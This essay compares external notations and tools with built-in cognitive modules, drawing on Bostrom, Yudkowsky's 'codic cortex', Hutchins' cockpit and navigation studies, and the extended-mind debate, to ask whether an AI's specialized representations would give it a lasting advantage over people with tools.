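# External notations and tools as human substitutes for built-in cognitive modules

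## What built-in and external representations are

People recognize a chair with no noticeable effort but have to work hard to check a geometry proof, even though recognizing the chair takes far more computation. The brain has to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene of separate objects from the flat patterns of light that reach the retinas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this contrast in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He argues that the brain has dedicated machinery for vision, which works unconsciously and requires no attention, but has none for textbook geometry, so people have to reason through it.

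An artificial intelligence might have dedicated machinery for subjects in which people have none. Bostrom mentions engineering, computer programming and business strategy. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) reports a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for a "codic cortex" that would model program code as the visual cortex models the visible world. But people seldom think about such subjects with their brains alone. They write numerals, rearrange equations, draw diagrams, run modelling software and share work among colleagues. Researchers in distributed cognition count all of this as part of the thinking, because they study people and their instruments together as one system that processes information. If people can get a specialized representation from outside their heads, how much advantage does a mind still gain from having the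 same representation built in?

### Modules and built-in representations

Psychologists use the word "module" in a narrow sense and a broad one. The narrow sense comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who in 1983 described modular systems by nine typical features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists all nine, including speed, operation that the person cannot switch off, fixed neural circuitry, an inborn schedule of development and, most important to Fodor, isolation from information elsewhere in the mind.

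In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) argue for the broad sense of "module", which Sotala adopts and which is better suited to comparing people with machines. They define a module by its function, meaning the operations it performs and the form its input must have. A system that judges how many objects are present can work only on a scene that another process has already divided into objects, and a system for perceiving speech only on representations of sound waves. Even modus ponens, the rule for inferring "B" from "if A, then B" and "A", has a restricted domain on this account, because it applies to statements about any subject but only to those in if-then form.

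This definition does not require a module to be innate or to have a particular location in the brain. Barrett and Kurzban do have evolved modules in mind, but Sotala extends the idea to modules that a digital mind might design for itself.

Specialization helps because most problems have too many possible solutions for an unguided search. A flat drawing fits indefinitely many solid objects, so a system that had to consider them all would never finish. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978), the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon sketched how a program could avoid this problem when interpreting a line drawing of a transparent cube. The program assumes every angle represents a right angle until it finds a contradiction. Many real objects violate that assumption, but for boxes it removes nearly all the work. A specialized process can have this kind of knowledge about its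 subject built in, which a general process lacks.

Barrett and Kurzban deliberately leave automatic operation out of their definition of a module, because some specialized processes may lack it. But automatic operation is essential to the argument about AI, since the ease of seeing makes vision such an attractive model for other subjects. For this dispute, then, a module is a part of a mind that specializes in one kind of information and processes it quickly and without deliberate effort.

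A representation is a form in which a mind, a page or a machine holds information, and the form makes some operations on that information easy and others hard. More exactly, Simon defines a representation by how it organizes the data and which operations on the data are "primitive", meaning fast and available without further work. In a list, for example, finding the next item is primitive. Built-in representations are the ones that a mind's own automatic processing uses, such as the solid shapes that human vision delivers. They can contain more than the senses received. The lines of the Necker cube, a drawing of a transparent cube, fit two readings equally well, with either of two opposite faces in front. Viewers nevertheless see a cube with a definite front, and after a moment they see it flip to the other reading.

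### External representations and offloading

An external representation is one outside the head that a person reads and changes, such as a written numeral, a diagram, or a model on a screen. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, count physical constraints as external representations, along with symbols. Their main case is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks of different sizes among three poles under a few rules. The player has to memorize some of the rules, but not the rule against moving a disk from the middle of a stack, because the pole and the disks on top make that move impossible. The stack itself represents this rule, so the player can obey it without ever having put it into words.

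An external representation on paper is only partly external. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, point out that a diagram on paper holds only the data, while the procedures for drawing conclusions from it are in the reader's memory. They use this to explain why students refuse to draw diagrams, a common complaint of physics professors. A student who has not learned to infer physics from a diagram gains nothing by drawing one. Software can carry out many of these procedures itself, but someone still has to know what to ask for and what the answer means.

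Cognitive offloading is a related idea, but it refers to actions, while external representations are things. Risko and Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), define it as physical action taken to reduce the mental demands of a task. Setting a phone reminder is offloading that produces an external representation. Tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture is also offloading, although it doesn't produce one.

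### The same information at different cost

Two representations are informationally equivalent if each can be derived from the other. They are computationally equivalent if they also allow the same inferences with about the same effort. Simon drew this distinction during the 1970s debate among psychologists over whether the mind contains anything like pictures, according to Waszek (2024) in *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?*

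A list of 1,000 names with telephone numbers holds the same information in random order as in alphabetical order, as long as the random order meant nothing. To find a name in the random list, a reader has to check the entries one by one, about 500 of them on average. In the alphabetical list, the reader can find any name in at most ten looks by checking the middle entry, seeing which half the name must be in, and repeating this with that half.

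Alphabetical order helps only readers who know the alphabet, and it doesn't help anyone who has a number and wants the name, because the numbers are in no order in either list. Sorting 1,000 names also takes roughly 9,000 comparisons, even with a good method, so reading down the random list is quicker for finding a single name. Sorting saves work overall only after about eighteen searches.

Simon's example shows that which representation is easiest to use depends on the reasoner. ABCD is a rectangle twice as wide as it is high. A line EF joins the midpoints of the long sides, and a diagonal runs from A to C. Do the two lines cross inside the rectangle? A reasoner could answer from the same facts in three ways. It could treat the description as a set of statements and prove the answer from the axioms of geometry. It could use coordinates, with D at (0, 0) and B at (2, 1), so that EF is the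 line x = 1, the diagonal is y = 1 − x/2, and they meet inside the rectangle at (1, ½). Or it could draw the figure and look. Simon judged that people would generally find the proof hardest and the drawing easiest, but he added "for human beings, at least". For a computer that does arithmetic in its hardware and has no visual system, the coordinates would be the easy route. Larkin and Simon accordingly insist that any comparison of two representations has to cover the operations available as well as the data.

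Most people who hear the rectangle problem picture the figure in their heads and need no paper. Simon also asked people, still without paper, to add a line from B to F, note the point H where it crosses the diagonal, and mark J, the midpoint of BF. Most could say that JH is shorter than HF, but fewer than half could say that HF is exactly twice as long. Simon gives no counts for these informal trials, but they suggest that even in geometry, where people can use their visual machinery, drawing the figure soon becomes useful.

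### What a module could offer that a tool might not

A built-in representation could help its owner by being fast to access, by needing no translation, by working automatically so that attention stays free, and by influencing which ideas occur to the owner. A tool may provide only some of these benefits.

Human vision sets a high standard for quick access to information. In one experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites from Fodor, people matched pictures in a rapid sequence to a description. They were right 70% of the time when each picture stayed up for an eighth of a second, and 96% of the time at a sixth of a second. A calculator multiplies faster than any person, but its user has to reach for it, press the keys and read the display, which takes longer than doing a small calculation mentally. In *Thinking with external representations*, Kirsh (2010) counts the effort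 of coordinating mental and external work separately from the effort of the work itself.

Translation means putting a problem into a form the tool can use and turning the result back into something the user understands. Vision spares people this work because they are consciously aware of a chair rather than a pattern of light. A mind with the right module may still have to translate, though, because modules have input requirements. An AI with an excellent internal representation of molecules would still have to convert a chemist's English description into that representation, and any ambiguity in the English would be as troublesome for the AI as for a person entering the description into modelling software. Once the problem is in that representation, the module could save the AI the effort of translating back and forth.

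Automatic processing leaves attention free for other tasks. Tools can provide much of this benefit, since nobody has to concentrate while a program runs, though the user usually has to concentrate before and after. But people cannot switch off automatic mental processing or inspect its intermediate steps, a drawback that tools mostly lack. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Measuring them with a ruler corrects the viewer's judgment of their lengths, but the lines still look unequal.

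The influence on ideas is the hardest of the four to replace. Larkin and Simon describe two parallel lines crossed by a third. This description mentions three lines and no angles, but anyone who draws the figure sees eight angles, which may bring to mind the theorem that solves the problem. Someone working only from the words might know the theorem but never think of it, because people recognize what is relevant only when it comes in a form they have learned to recognize. A chess expert, for example, sees an open file, a column of empty squares running toward the opponent's side, where a beginner sees only separate empty squares.

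Tools can also prompt ideas. Kirsh observes that holding a ruler suggests measuring and holding a protractor suggests angles. But a person who does not suspect that a problem is geometrical will not pick up either tool, whereas a built-in module runs on any suitable input, whether or not the person expects it to help.

How much these differences matter depends on whether they grow as problems get harder. Simon allows a looser kind of computational equivalence, in which one representation may take longer to use than the other as long as the ratio stays fixed, as when the same program runs on a slower machine. If a person with good software needs ten times as long as an AI with a module, on easy and hard problems alike, then more time will make up the difference, or more people where the work can be divided. But the ratio between the random and alphabetical lists grows with their length. The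 random list takes about fifty times as many looks at 1,000 names, and about 25,000 times as many at a million. If the gap between tools and modules grows like this, there will be problems that an AI solves in an afternoon and that people with tools never finish.

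## The case that built-in representations give AI a lasting advantage

The fullest case for built-in representations starts from programming, where people already have many tools. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, published in a book in 2007), Yudkowsky, then a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, lists advantages that other minds might have over human ones, with new senses first. He argues that human programmers have no sense for machine instructions, so they have to get by on "abstract reasoning plus compilers". (Compilers translate code people can read into instructions a processor can run.) A small change will usually crash ordinary software, and he takes this fragility as a sign of how awkwardly people program.

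He compares the human programmer to a blind painter who lacks even a visual cortex and has to paint one pixel at a time. An AI with a sense for code might therefore program better than people while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive. This is a strong claim, because it means the right representation could make up for a lack of general ability.

### The codic cortex

Yudkowsky had described this sense, the codic cortex, two years earlier in a mailing list message, *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000). The message begins with how a person reads a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The reader works out what each line does, then builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. Any step of that argument may be wrong, which is why programs need debugging. Unless the program is very small, the reader also loses track of how the lines relate to the whole, and reasons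 about what the code should do instead of about the code itself.

An AI with a codic cortex would see as much code at once as its working memory could hold. The codic cortex would detect low-level features first and build higher-level ones from them, much as vision builds objects from edges. One low-level feature might be that a line follows a pointer (a stored memory address) without checking that it is valid. Another might be that every pointer reaching that line is certain to be valid, so the missing check does no harm. At higher levels, the AI might perceive how cleanly a program divides into separate parts, or even have intuitions about its elegance. Yudkowsky suggested that such perceptions could come from running each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to build a statistical picture of what the line does.

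The codic cortex would perceive code but would not write it. When a critic complained that the idea stretched the usual notion of a sense too far, Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Re: A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness* that the visual cortex doesn't design skyscrapers either. He also denied that code is abstract by nature. People who regain their sight after long blindness have to reason consciously about what they see, even to tell a smooth texture from a wavy one, and he thought programmers had to reason about code in the same way.

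The analogy shows that one mind may have to reason through a task that another does without effort, but not that code is such a task. Vision can be effortless partly because the visible world is so regular, and code might not be regular enough.

### What stays the same when the code changes

Sotala also argues that specialized processes are efficient because of regularities in the problems they handle. He adopts Yudkowsky's view that a sense works by finding invariants, the things that stay the same while the raw input changes. For example, a blue object sends different wavelengths to the eye under different lighting, but people still see it as blue.

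Yudkowsky drew this lesson from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on color. Natural surfaces vary along roughly five to seven dimensions in how they reflect light, more than the three kinds of color receptor in the human eye can tell apart. But natural lighting varies along only three dimensions, so three kinds of receptor are exactly enough to correct for it. As a result, people can't distinguish some surfaces by color, but they can recognize the same surface at noon and at sunset.

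For code, both writers use the example of two programs that compute Fibonacci numbers, the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The programs may look nothing alike, but a codic cortex should present them as the same piece of code. A recursive program finds F(10) by first finding F(9) and F(8), and finds each of those in the same way until it reaches F(1) = 1 and F(0) = 0. An iterative program starts with the pair (0, 1) and replaces (a, b) with (b, a + b) ten times, after which the first number is the answer, 55.

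Yudkowsky compares the recursive and iterative Fibonacci programs to a chess pawn tilted first one way and then the other. The viewer sees that it is the same pawn and that its angle has changed. With code, the difference between two versions can matter a great deal. The simple recursive program makes 177 calls to compute F(10) and about 2.7 million to compute F(30), which takes the iterative program 30 steps. A useful codic cortex would have to show both that the two programs give the same results and that the recursive one takes far more computation.

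In *sensory modality for code*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal on the web forum LessWrong, one participant doubts that code is regular enough for this to work. Vision can discard most of its input because one square foot of wall is much like the next, but a single wrong bit in a program can make it crash or let an attacker in. Another points out that many properties programmers care about are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine them for every program. Whether two programs always give the same output is one such property, so no codic cortex could spot every pair like the Fibonacci programs.

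Yudkowsky replied to the point about undecidability that a codic cortex would only have to handle the kinds of programs that people and AIs actually write. In human vision, only the first stage, the light-sensitive cells of the retina, works on every possible image. All the later stages depend on images being of the kind the world normally produces. He would therefore regard a codic cortex that handled every possible program equally well as probably a design mistake.

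This is a weaker answer to the point about single bits. A sense that simplifies its input will be subject to illusions, and an illusion about code may mean missing a security hole. The LessWrong discussion mentions the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write programs that look innocent but do something harmful. An AI with a codic cortex would still need proofs or tests to catch such programs, though the cortex could help a lot by narrowing down where to look.

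### Why a spreadsheet is not a budgetary cortex

In his message about the codic cortex, Yudkowsky argued that the specialized processing people already get from software is not equivalent to a built-in sense, because a sense is part of a larger mind that uses it to form concepts. He asked whether a spreadsheet is "a budgetary cortex" and whether Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a chess cortex, and he answered no to both. A spreadsheet represents budgets very well, and an AI might benefit from a real budgetary cortex with some of the same structure, but a spreadsheet on its own doesn't support forming concepts. He also excluded optimizing compilers, although a codic cortex would do some of the same things.

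Deep Blue failed Yudkowsky's test because, as he understood its design, it extracted features from individual boards and never detected patterns that recurred across the many boards in its search. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Deep Blue - white paper*, had already attributed its victory to brute force. Kasparov also lacked a chess cortex, but he had formed very powerful concepts about the boards he saw with his ordinary visual cortex.

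These answers don't settle the question about tools. Deep Blue won the match without any of Kasparov's concepts. And a spreadsheet's user forms concepts even though the spreadsheet doesn't. An accountant who sees in a column of totals that costs jump every March has learned something about the business with the spreadsheet's help. The fair comparison is between an AI with a budgetary cortex and an accountant with a spreadsheet. To show that the AI would still be better off, Yudkowsky needs to say what is wrong with the connection between the accountant and the spreadsheet.

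### Kasparov's search trees

The second advantage on Yudkowsky's list, which he calls the blending of deliberate and automatic processes, would partly provide this. The human brain is very poor at moving processing power between its systems, so people can't reassign the visual cortex to long division. A mind running on a computer might be able to make such transfers. It could speed up simple, routine deliberation until it was more like running an algorithm, or deliberate about things that happen automatically in people, such as how to encode a new concept. It could also write a new program and make it part of its own thinking. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov connecting his brain to a computer and writing search trees, which lay out possible moves and replies to some depth, to feed into his intuitive perception of the chessboard.

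This would be quite different from consulting a chess program. Suppose Kasparov thinks of sacrificing a knight, enters the move into the program, and reads that it loses. He has learned one fact about a move he had already thought of. The board looks the same to him as before, and similar sacrifices will keep coming to him intuitively until he has seen enough of them fail.

If the search were part of his perception, the sacrifice would look bad from the start, as a chair with a missing leg looks unsteady. Bad moves he would never have thought to enter would look bad too, and good moves he might have overlooked would stand out. He would begin planning with the search's results already in view. He could also adjust the search as he played, for example by looking deeper at attacks on his king when he sensed danger there.

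A program that runs constantly and displays a score for every legal move would remove some of the difference, since Kasparov would no longer have to decide what to ask. He would still have to read the scores and work out the reasons for them. But the example is imaginary and doesn't show how much the closer connection would help. The connected Kasparov might play only slightly better than Kasparov with a screen, and the program alone might beat both.

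The connection between a person and a tool is narrow because everything has to pass through the senses. Sotala cites the software engineer Fred Brooks's observation that nobody can visualize software as they can a physical product, and that any picture of it covers only a small part. In *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, a commenter on a draft of Sotala's paper notes that people can acquire something like new senses from a belt that buzzes to show compass direction, or from electrical prickles on the tongue, but that it would be hard to find a more direct way to show them code than a flat image. An upload, a human mind copied into software, could feed a program's bits straight into its simulated neurons and let them adapt. The commenter adds that chips designed for a single algorithm can speed it up enormously, but that people have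 only ever benefited from them "indirectly as tools".

### The argument in steps

Bostrom extends the argument beyond programming. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he says people seem to have dedicated machinery for music, language and social life as well as vision. For subjects such as engineering, they have to rely on "clunky general-purpose cognition", which he thinks would leave them at a big disadvantage to an artificial mind with specialized support.

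One can see programmers' tools as further evidence of their handicap. Compilers spare them from writing machine instructions, type systems reject operations on the wrong kind of data, and garbage collectors free memory that a program no longer needs. On this view, all three are crutches that often make programs slower and that a mind with a good enough model of code could do without. People also leave good tools unused when using them takes too much work. For example, computer scientists know how to prove that a program is correct, but the proofs are so laborious that most programmers find it easier to release the code and fix the bugs afterwards. A programmer may even run a loop to see whether it should start at zero or one instead of working it out first.

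The whole argument can be set out as follows:

1. A mind with specialized, automatic machinery for a subject handles that subject faster and with less effort than a mind without it.
2. Programming, engineering and similar subjects are regular enough for such machinery to work.
3. An AI could have this machinery, because its designers or the AI itself could add it.
4. Human brains do not have this machinery and cannot acquire it.
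5. People must therefore do without specialized support in these subjects. *(This is the premise that external tools threaten.)*
6. So an AI with this machinery would have a large and lasting advantage over people.

Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because external tools may supply what a brain lacks. According to the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, performance on a standard production-planning problem improved about 43 million times between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Sotala cites this to show how much a digital mind might gain by improving its own algorithms, but human planners can get the same gain by running the software.

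This objection is stronger against Bostrom's version, because he says people have to rely on general-purpose thinking. Yudkowsky's description of the human position already included compilers, so his case didn't depend on people having no tools.

### The argument restated for people with tools

Defenders of the argument can grant people every tool they like and still claim that AI's advantage comes from integration. Bostrom comes close to this when he discusses hardware. He writes that many mental tasks would go much better if fast sequential processing "complemented" the brain's pattern matching and the two were integrated. Anyone with a computer already has fast sequential processing, but it isn't integrated with their brain.

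The LessWrong discussion has a simple example of what integration involves. An AI watches a game of robot soccer through a camera above the field. The camera sends it plenty of signals, but these don't amount to a sense until some process turns them into the positions of the ball and the robots, in the form the AI uses to think about the game. The restated argument runs:

1. The value of a specialized process depends on how closely it is connected to the rest of a mind, that is, on whether it runs without being asked, whether its results arrive in a form ready for thought, and whether thought can redirect it.
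2. An AI can connect such a process directly to its thinking, while people can reach theirs only through their senses and their hands.
3. Hard problems take many exchanges between the specialized process and the rest of thought, and people cannot hand most of these exchanges over to the tool in one batch.
4. So an AI keeps an advantage even over people whose tools are as good as its own machinery.

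The third premise is the doubtful one. Suppose a problem takes 10,000 exchanges. At 20 seconds each, a person with a tool needs about 56 hours, while an AI that takes a tenth of a second per exchange needs about 17 minutes. If each question follows from the last answer by a fixed rule, the person can write that rule into a program and replace the 10,000 exchanges with one. The person falls behind only when each answer calls for fresh judgment. Even then, the AI's speed advantage stays at a factor of 200 whatever the size of the problem, and more time or more people can sometimes make up for it.

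The gap would grow with the difficulty of the problem only if people missed things that the AI's built-in modules detect automatically. This could well happen in large programs. A program with 1,000 functions has 499,500 pairs of functions that might interfere, and one with 10,000 has nearly 50 million. A programmer checks the few pairs that seem suspicious, so the share left unchecked rises as the program grows. If a codic cortex worked as Yudkowsky hoped, the AI would see any interference within the code it held in working memory. Software can check every pair too, but the programmer then has to read the warnings and decide which matter.

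### What would count against it

Yudkowsky, Sotala and Bostrom all argue from what a designer could build, and none of them measures the benefit of a built-in representation. Yudkowsky says his paper describes intelligence but not how to build it, and he was still looking for the money to try. In 2002 he thought no existing AI could work out for itself what two versions of a stack, a simple way of storing data, have in common. Sotala presents new senses for other subjects as speculation. Language models later learned to write working programs without anyone designing a codic cortex for them, and it would take experiments to find out whether they learned something similar in training.

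The restated argument makes claims that experiments could refute. The most direct test would connect the same specialized process to the same AI system first inside the system's own processing and then as an outside program that the system has to call. If the system did equally well both ways, even as the problems got harder, close integration would matter much less than the first premise requires. This would not quite settle the question for people, because an AI can call an outside program far faster than a person can type and read.

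One test of the argument would compare an AI with programmers using the best available analysis software, on programs of increasing size. If the programmers found the same faults but took, say, fifty times as long at every size, the AI's only advantage would be speed. If they found a smaller and smaller share of the faults that the AI found as the programs grew, however long they had, that would support the argument, unless the AI's general ability explained the difference. The second premise would be too strong if years of using a tool taught people to see the relevant features at once, even with the tool switched off, because they would have built some of the connection inside their own heads.

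## The case that people already have specialized representations outside their heads

Yudkowsky and Bostrom compare an AI with a person who occasionally consults a tool. Their opponents think this comparison leaves out most of what lets people do complex work. People have always needed charts, dials, software or colleagues to bring a warship into harbor, land an airliner or design a processor, so an AI would have to outperform the whole system of people and tools. If that system already contains the specialized representations that brains lack, building them into a mind might add little.

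### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, worked out one example in detail. An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly before landing, the crew extends slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the rear edge, which enlarge the wing and give it more lift. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, and a plane flying much slower may stall, meaning the wing abruptly loses its lift. The crew can't extend everything early, because high speeds put heavy loads on the flaps. So they have to make each change close to the right speed, which depends on the plane's weight.

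Hutchins (1995), in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, follows these speeds through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80. One pilot flies the plane while a second pilot talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists and operates the other systems. The speeds change form several times on their way to the wings:

| Where the information is | Its form there | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
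| Weight display | A number, such as 121,600 pounds | The second pilot reads it |
| Booklet of speed cards | A weight and its safe speeds, together on one page | The second pilot finds the page for 122,000 pounds and posts it where both can see it |
| Speech | Spoken numbers | The second pilot reads out the speeds and the flying pilot repeats them |
| Rims of the two airspeed dials | Positions of "speed bugs", small sliding pointers | Each pilot slides the bugs to the speeds on the card |
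| Needle on each dial | Distance between the needle and the next bug | The flying pilot sees the needle nearing a bug and calls out the next wing setting |
| Flap handle | A label beside each position | The second pilot moves the handle to the label that matches the words |

Each of these steps is easy. Before the cards were printed, engineers calculated how fast a plane of each weight has to fly to stay in the air, so the pilots don't have to. Each card lists a weight and the speeds for it, and the second pilot only has to find the card that matches the plane's weight. The card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots for a wing with nothing extended, 177 with slats only, 152 with flaps at 15 degrees, and 128 for landing with flaps at 40 degrees. Once the bugs are set to those speeds, the flying pilot needs neither the weight nor the numbers. Together, the pilots and their instruments produce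 a wing setting that depends on both weight and airspeed, without either pilot working out the relationship.

Hutchins thinks pilots and psychologists are mistaken in their usual description of speed bugs, the markers on an airspeed dial, as memory aids. Without the bugs, a pilot would have to remember each speed and its matching setting, read the dial, and compare two numbers. With them, the pilot only has to see whether the needle is close to a mark. The bugs reduce how much the pilot has to remember without improving the pilot's memory. Hutchins therefore says that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds.

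Another bug, called the salmon bug for its color, marks the target speed for the final approach, and the second pilot has to call out any difference of more than five knots. Instead of subtracting one speed from the other, the pilot can check whether the needle points at any part of the bug's base, which covers about ten knots on the dial. The engineers had not planned this use. The engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar dial on the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the width of the base is not in them.

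The bugs shape how pilots see the dial, much as Yudkowsky imagined search trees shaping how Kasparov saw the chessboard. Pilots learn to see regions of the dial as particular wing settings, and the region below the last bug as dangerous. People have no module for stall speeds, but they are very good at seeing whether two marks are close together, and the dial lets them judge speeds that way. An external representation doesn't have to replace a missing module if it can turn the problem into one that an existing module can solve.

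The same thing happens on a larger scale in navigation. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) describes how a team on a US Navy ship finds the ship's position. Sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks and report their compass bearings, a recorder writes the bearings down, and a plotter draws a line on the chart from each landmark. The ship is at the point where the lines cross. The plotter only has to draw straight lines, whereas someone without the chart would have to solve simultaneous equations containing the tangents of the bearings. The sailors taking the bearings don't need to know where the ship is.

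These systems work well partly because their tasks repeat. Planes slow down for landing in much the same way every time, so the crew can look up all the speeds in a quiet period and use them ten or fifteen minutes later, when they are much busier. This weakens the argument that people lose too much time consulting their tools, since they can do some of the consulting in advance. But a programmer hunting for an unfamiliar fault can't prepare this way.

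Someone also has to invent a good external representation for each subject, and people using it can still make mistakes. Hutchins notes that pilots copying speeds from the card probably err most often by swapping digits. His account is also deliberately simplified and follows an airline's manual more closely than any particular flight. The later paper *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* says this approach improves on studies of individual pilots but still falls short of describing the whole cockpit. The cockpit example therefore shows that a system can have an ability that none of its members exercises alone, but not that such a system would match a mind with the same ability built in.

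### Otto's notebook

Hutchins treats the cockpit as a system that processes information, which doesn't require him to claim that a speed bug is part of anyone's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers make this bolder claim about some of the things people use. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape by pressing a button or imagine it rotated. Kirsh and his colleague Paul Maglio found that imagining a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while using the button takes about 300, with 200 to select it and 100 for the turn itself. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit.

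Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. It seems natural to count what the implant does as part of the player's thinking. But the button does the same job in the same way, and Clark and Chalmers find no difference except that it works outside the skull. They conclude that if people would readily count a process as part of someone's thinking when it happened in the head, they should also count it when it happens outside. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

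The implant is very close to the kind of module that Yudkowsky had in mind. By these figures, the button saves a player about 700 milliseconds compared with imagining the turn, and an implant that took no time to select would save at most another 200, so the tool provides most of the benefit for this task. Still, the implant would be three times as fast as the button, which could matter a great deal to someone who had to make thousands of turns in a row. Clark and Chalmers were asking a different question, whether the button and the implant are the same kind of thing, and they gave the implant the computer's speed so that speed would not affect the comparison.

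Their best-known example is about memory. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

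Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, can get at it easily, and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry at some point, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary. They expect the internet to fail several of these conditions for most people, but certain files on someone's own computer might meet them.

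In answering an objection, Clark and Chalmers grant that Inga's memory probably has a "high-bandwidth" link to the rest of her thinking, while Otto has only a "low-grade connection" to his notebook. They reply that a person whose brain had an equally poor link to its own memory would still have beliefs, although her thinking might be less efficient. This is a good reply to someone who denies that Otto believes anything about the museum. For AI, though, the concession matters more than their conclusion, because Yudkowsky's argument for built-in representations depends on that loss of efficiency, which their reply leaves unanswered.

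### Coupled to a mind or part of it

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of concluding that an object is part of someone's thinking because it interacts closely with the thinker. They point out that nerves make muscles contract without being part of the muscles. They add that a rock would not become part of a man's memory just because he always carried it, used it a lot and trusted it completely.

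Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", something in a process itself that makes it thinking. They suggest that thoughts have a meaning of their own, while a word or a warning light has only the meaning people agree to give it. Brains also process information in their own way. Psychologists have found laws of human memory and perception, and Adams and Aizawa see little chance of finding similar laws that cover both brains and gadgets. They present this as what current evidence supports, and admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

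Clark replies that coupling mainly explains ownership. The two halves of the brain count as one system rather than two separate processors partly because of the dense two-way traffic between them. The right kind of traffic could make an outside resource part of a person's system in the same way. *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), a critical blog post that quotes this reply, objects that owning a thing doesn't determine what it is, since a person can own a mere tool.

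The charge of fallacy seems unfair to the original argument. Clark and Chalmers cite Otto's closeness to his notebook, but they also argue that the notebook stores and supplies information as memory does, which a rock does not. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, although they add the demanding condition that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means. Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) also defends the extended mind, so the question was still open almost twenty years after Otto first appeared.

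Other defenders rely less on similarity between tools and brains. Sutton, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *The psychology of memory, extended cognition, and socially distributed remembering*, argue from complementarity, the idea that inner and outer resources work well together because they have different strengths. P2P Foundation's *Extended Mind Hypothesis* quotes the philosopher John Sutton's summary of some of these differences, drawn from the psychologist Merlin Donald. External symbols last longer than memories in the brain, hold more, pass more easily from one medium to another, and allow more ways of finding and rearranging what they contain. On this view, the differences Adams and Aizawa find between brains and gadgets are a reason to use the gadgets, since a notebook that worked just like Otto's failing memory would be no use to him.

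Complementarity is also a better answer to Yudkowsky than parity is in defending what people can do with tools. An accountant's spreadsheet is useful partly because it differs from a budgetary cortex. It adds thousands of figures without error, and a budgetary cortex that simplified its input, as human vision does, might be worse at that. How well the accountant and the spreadsheet work together remains in dispute, and an AI with both abilities in one system might still do better.

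Deciding what counts as part of a mind wouldn't settle this. Whatever people agreed on, Otto would take just as long to find the page in his notebook, and long multiplication would still be far easier with a pencil. The philosopher Michael Wheeler uses multiplication to show where the two sides differ. Both can accept that pen and paper turn a hard problem into several simpler ones and store the intermediate results. They disagree only about whether the pen and paper are part of the thinking or an aid to it.

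Clark and Chalmers's conditions are also a poor guide to how useful a tool is. Suppose an engineer runs a program once a month to see whether a bridge design will hold, waits an hour for the result and doesn't trust it until she has checked it. The program doesn't meet the conditions of constant use, easy access and automatic trust, but it may save her years of work. A list of friends' birthdays that she keeps in her pocket could meet all three and save her almost no work. Easy access and trust still make a tool more useful, because they make it quicker to use.

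### Tools all the way down

Some critics of the idea of superintelligence object to separating intelligence from tools. Magnus Vinding, in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), disputes the claim that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. A clever person with no arms or legs would not get away from a lion. People had hands, voices, an upright walk and brains that could absorb culture, and over many generations these let them build tools that kept lions at a distance. Vinding sees "tools all the way down", since he regards the structures of the brain as tools too, and DNA as a tool that built them.

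On this view, a brain module and a computer program are both specialized tools, so an AI that gains a new module adds one more tool to a very large collection. Vinding accepts that differences in mental ability have large consequences in many situations. But he thinks progress comes from many specialized advances that reinforce one another. For example, better materials make it easier to harvest energy, which leads to more knowledge and still better materials. He doesn't expect this process to speed up suddenly when a single quantity called intelligence crosses a threshold.

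The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam has made a related argument about companies. A chip maker such as Intel combines thousands of people with a great deal of computing power, which makes it much more capable than any one person. It also uses computers to design the chips for the next computers. Systems of people and tools have therefore helped design their own successors for decades, and chips have improved fast but remained under human control.

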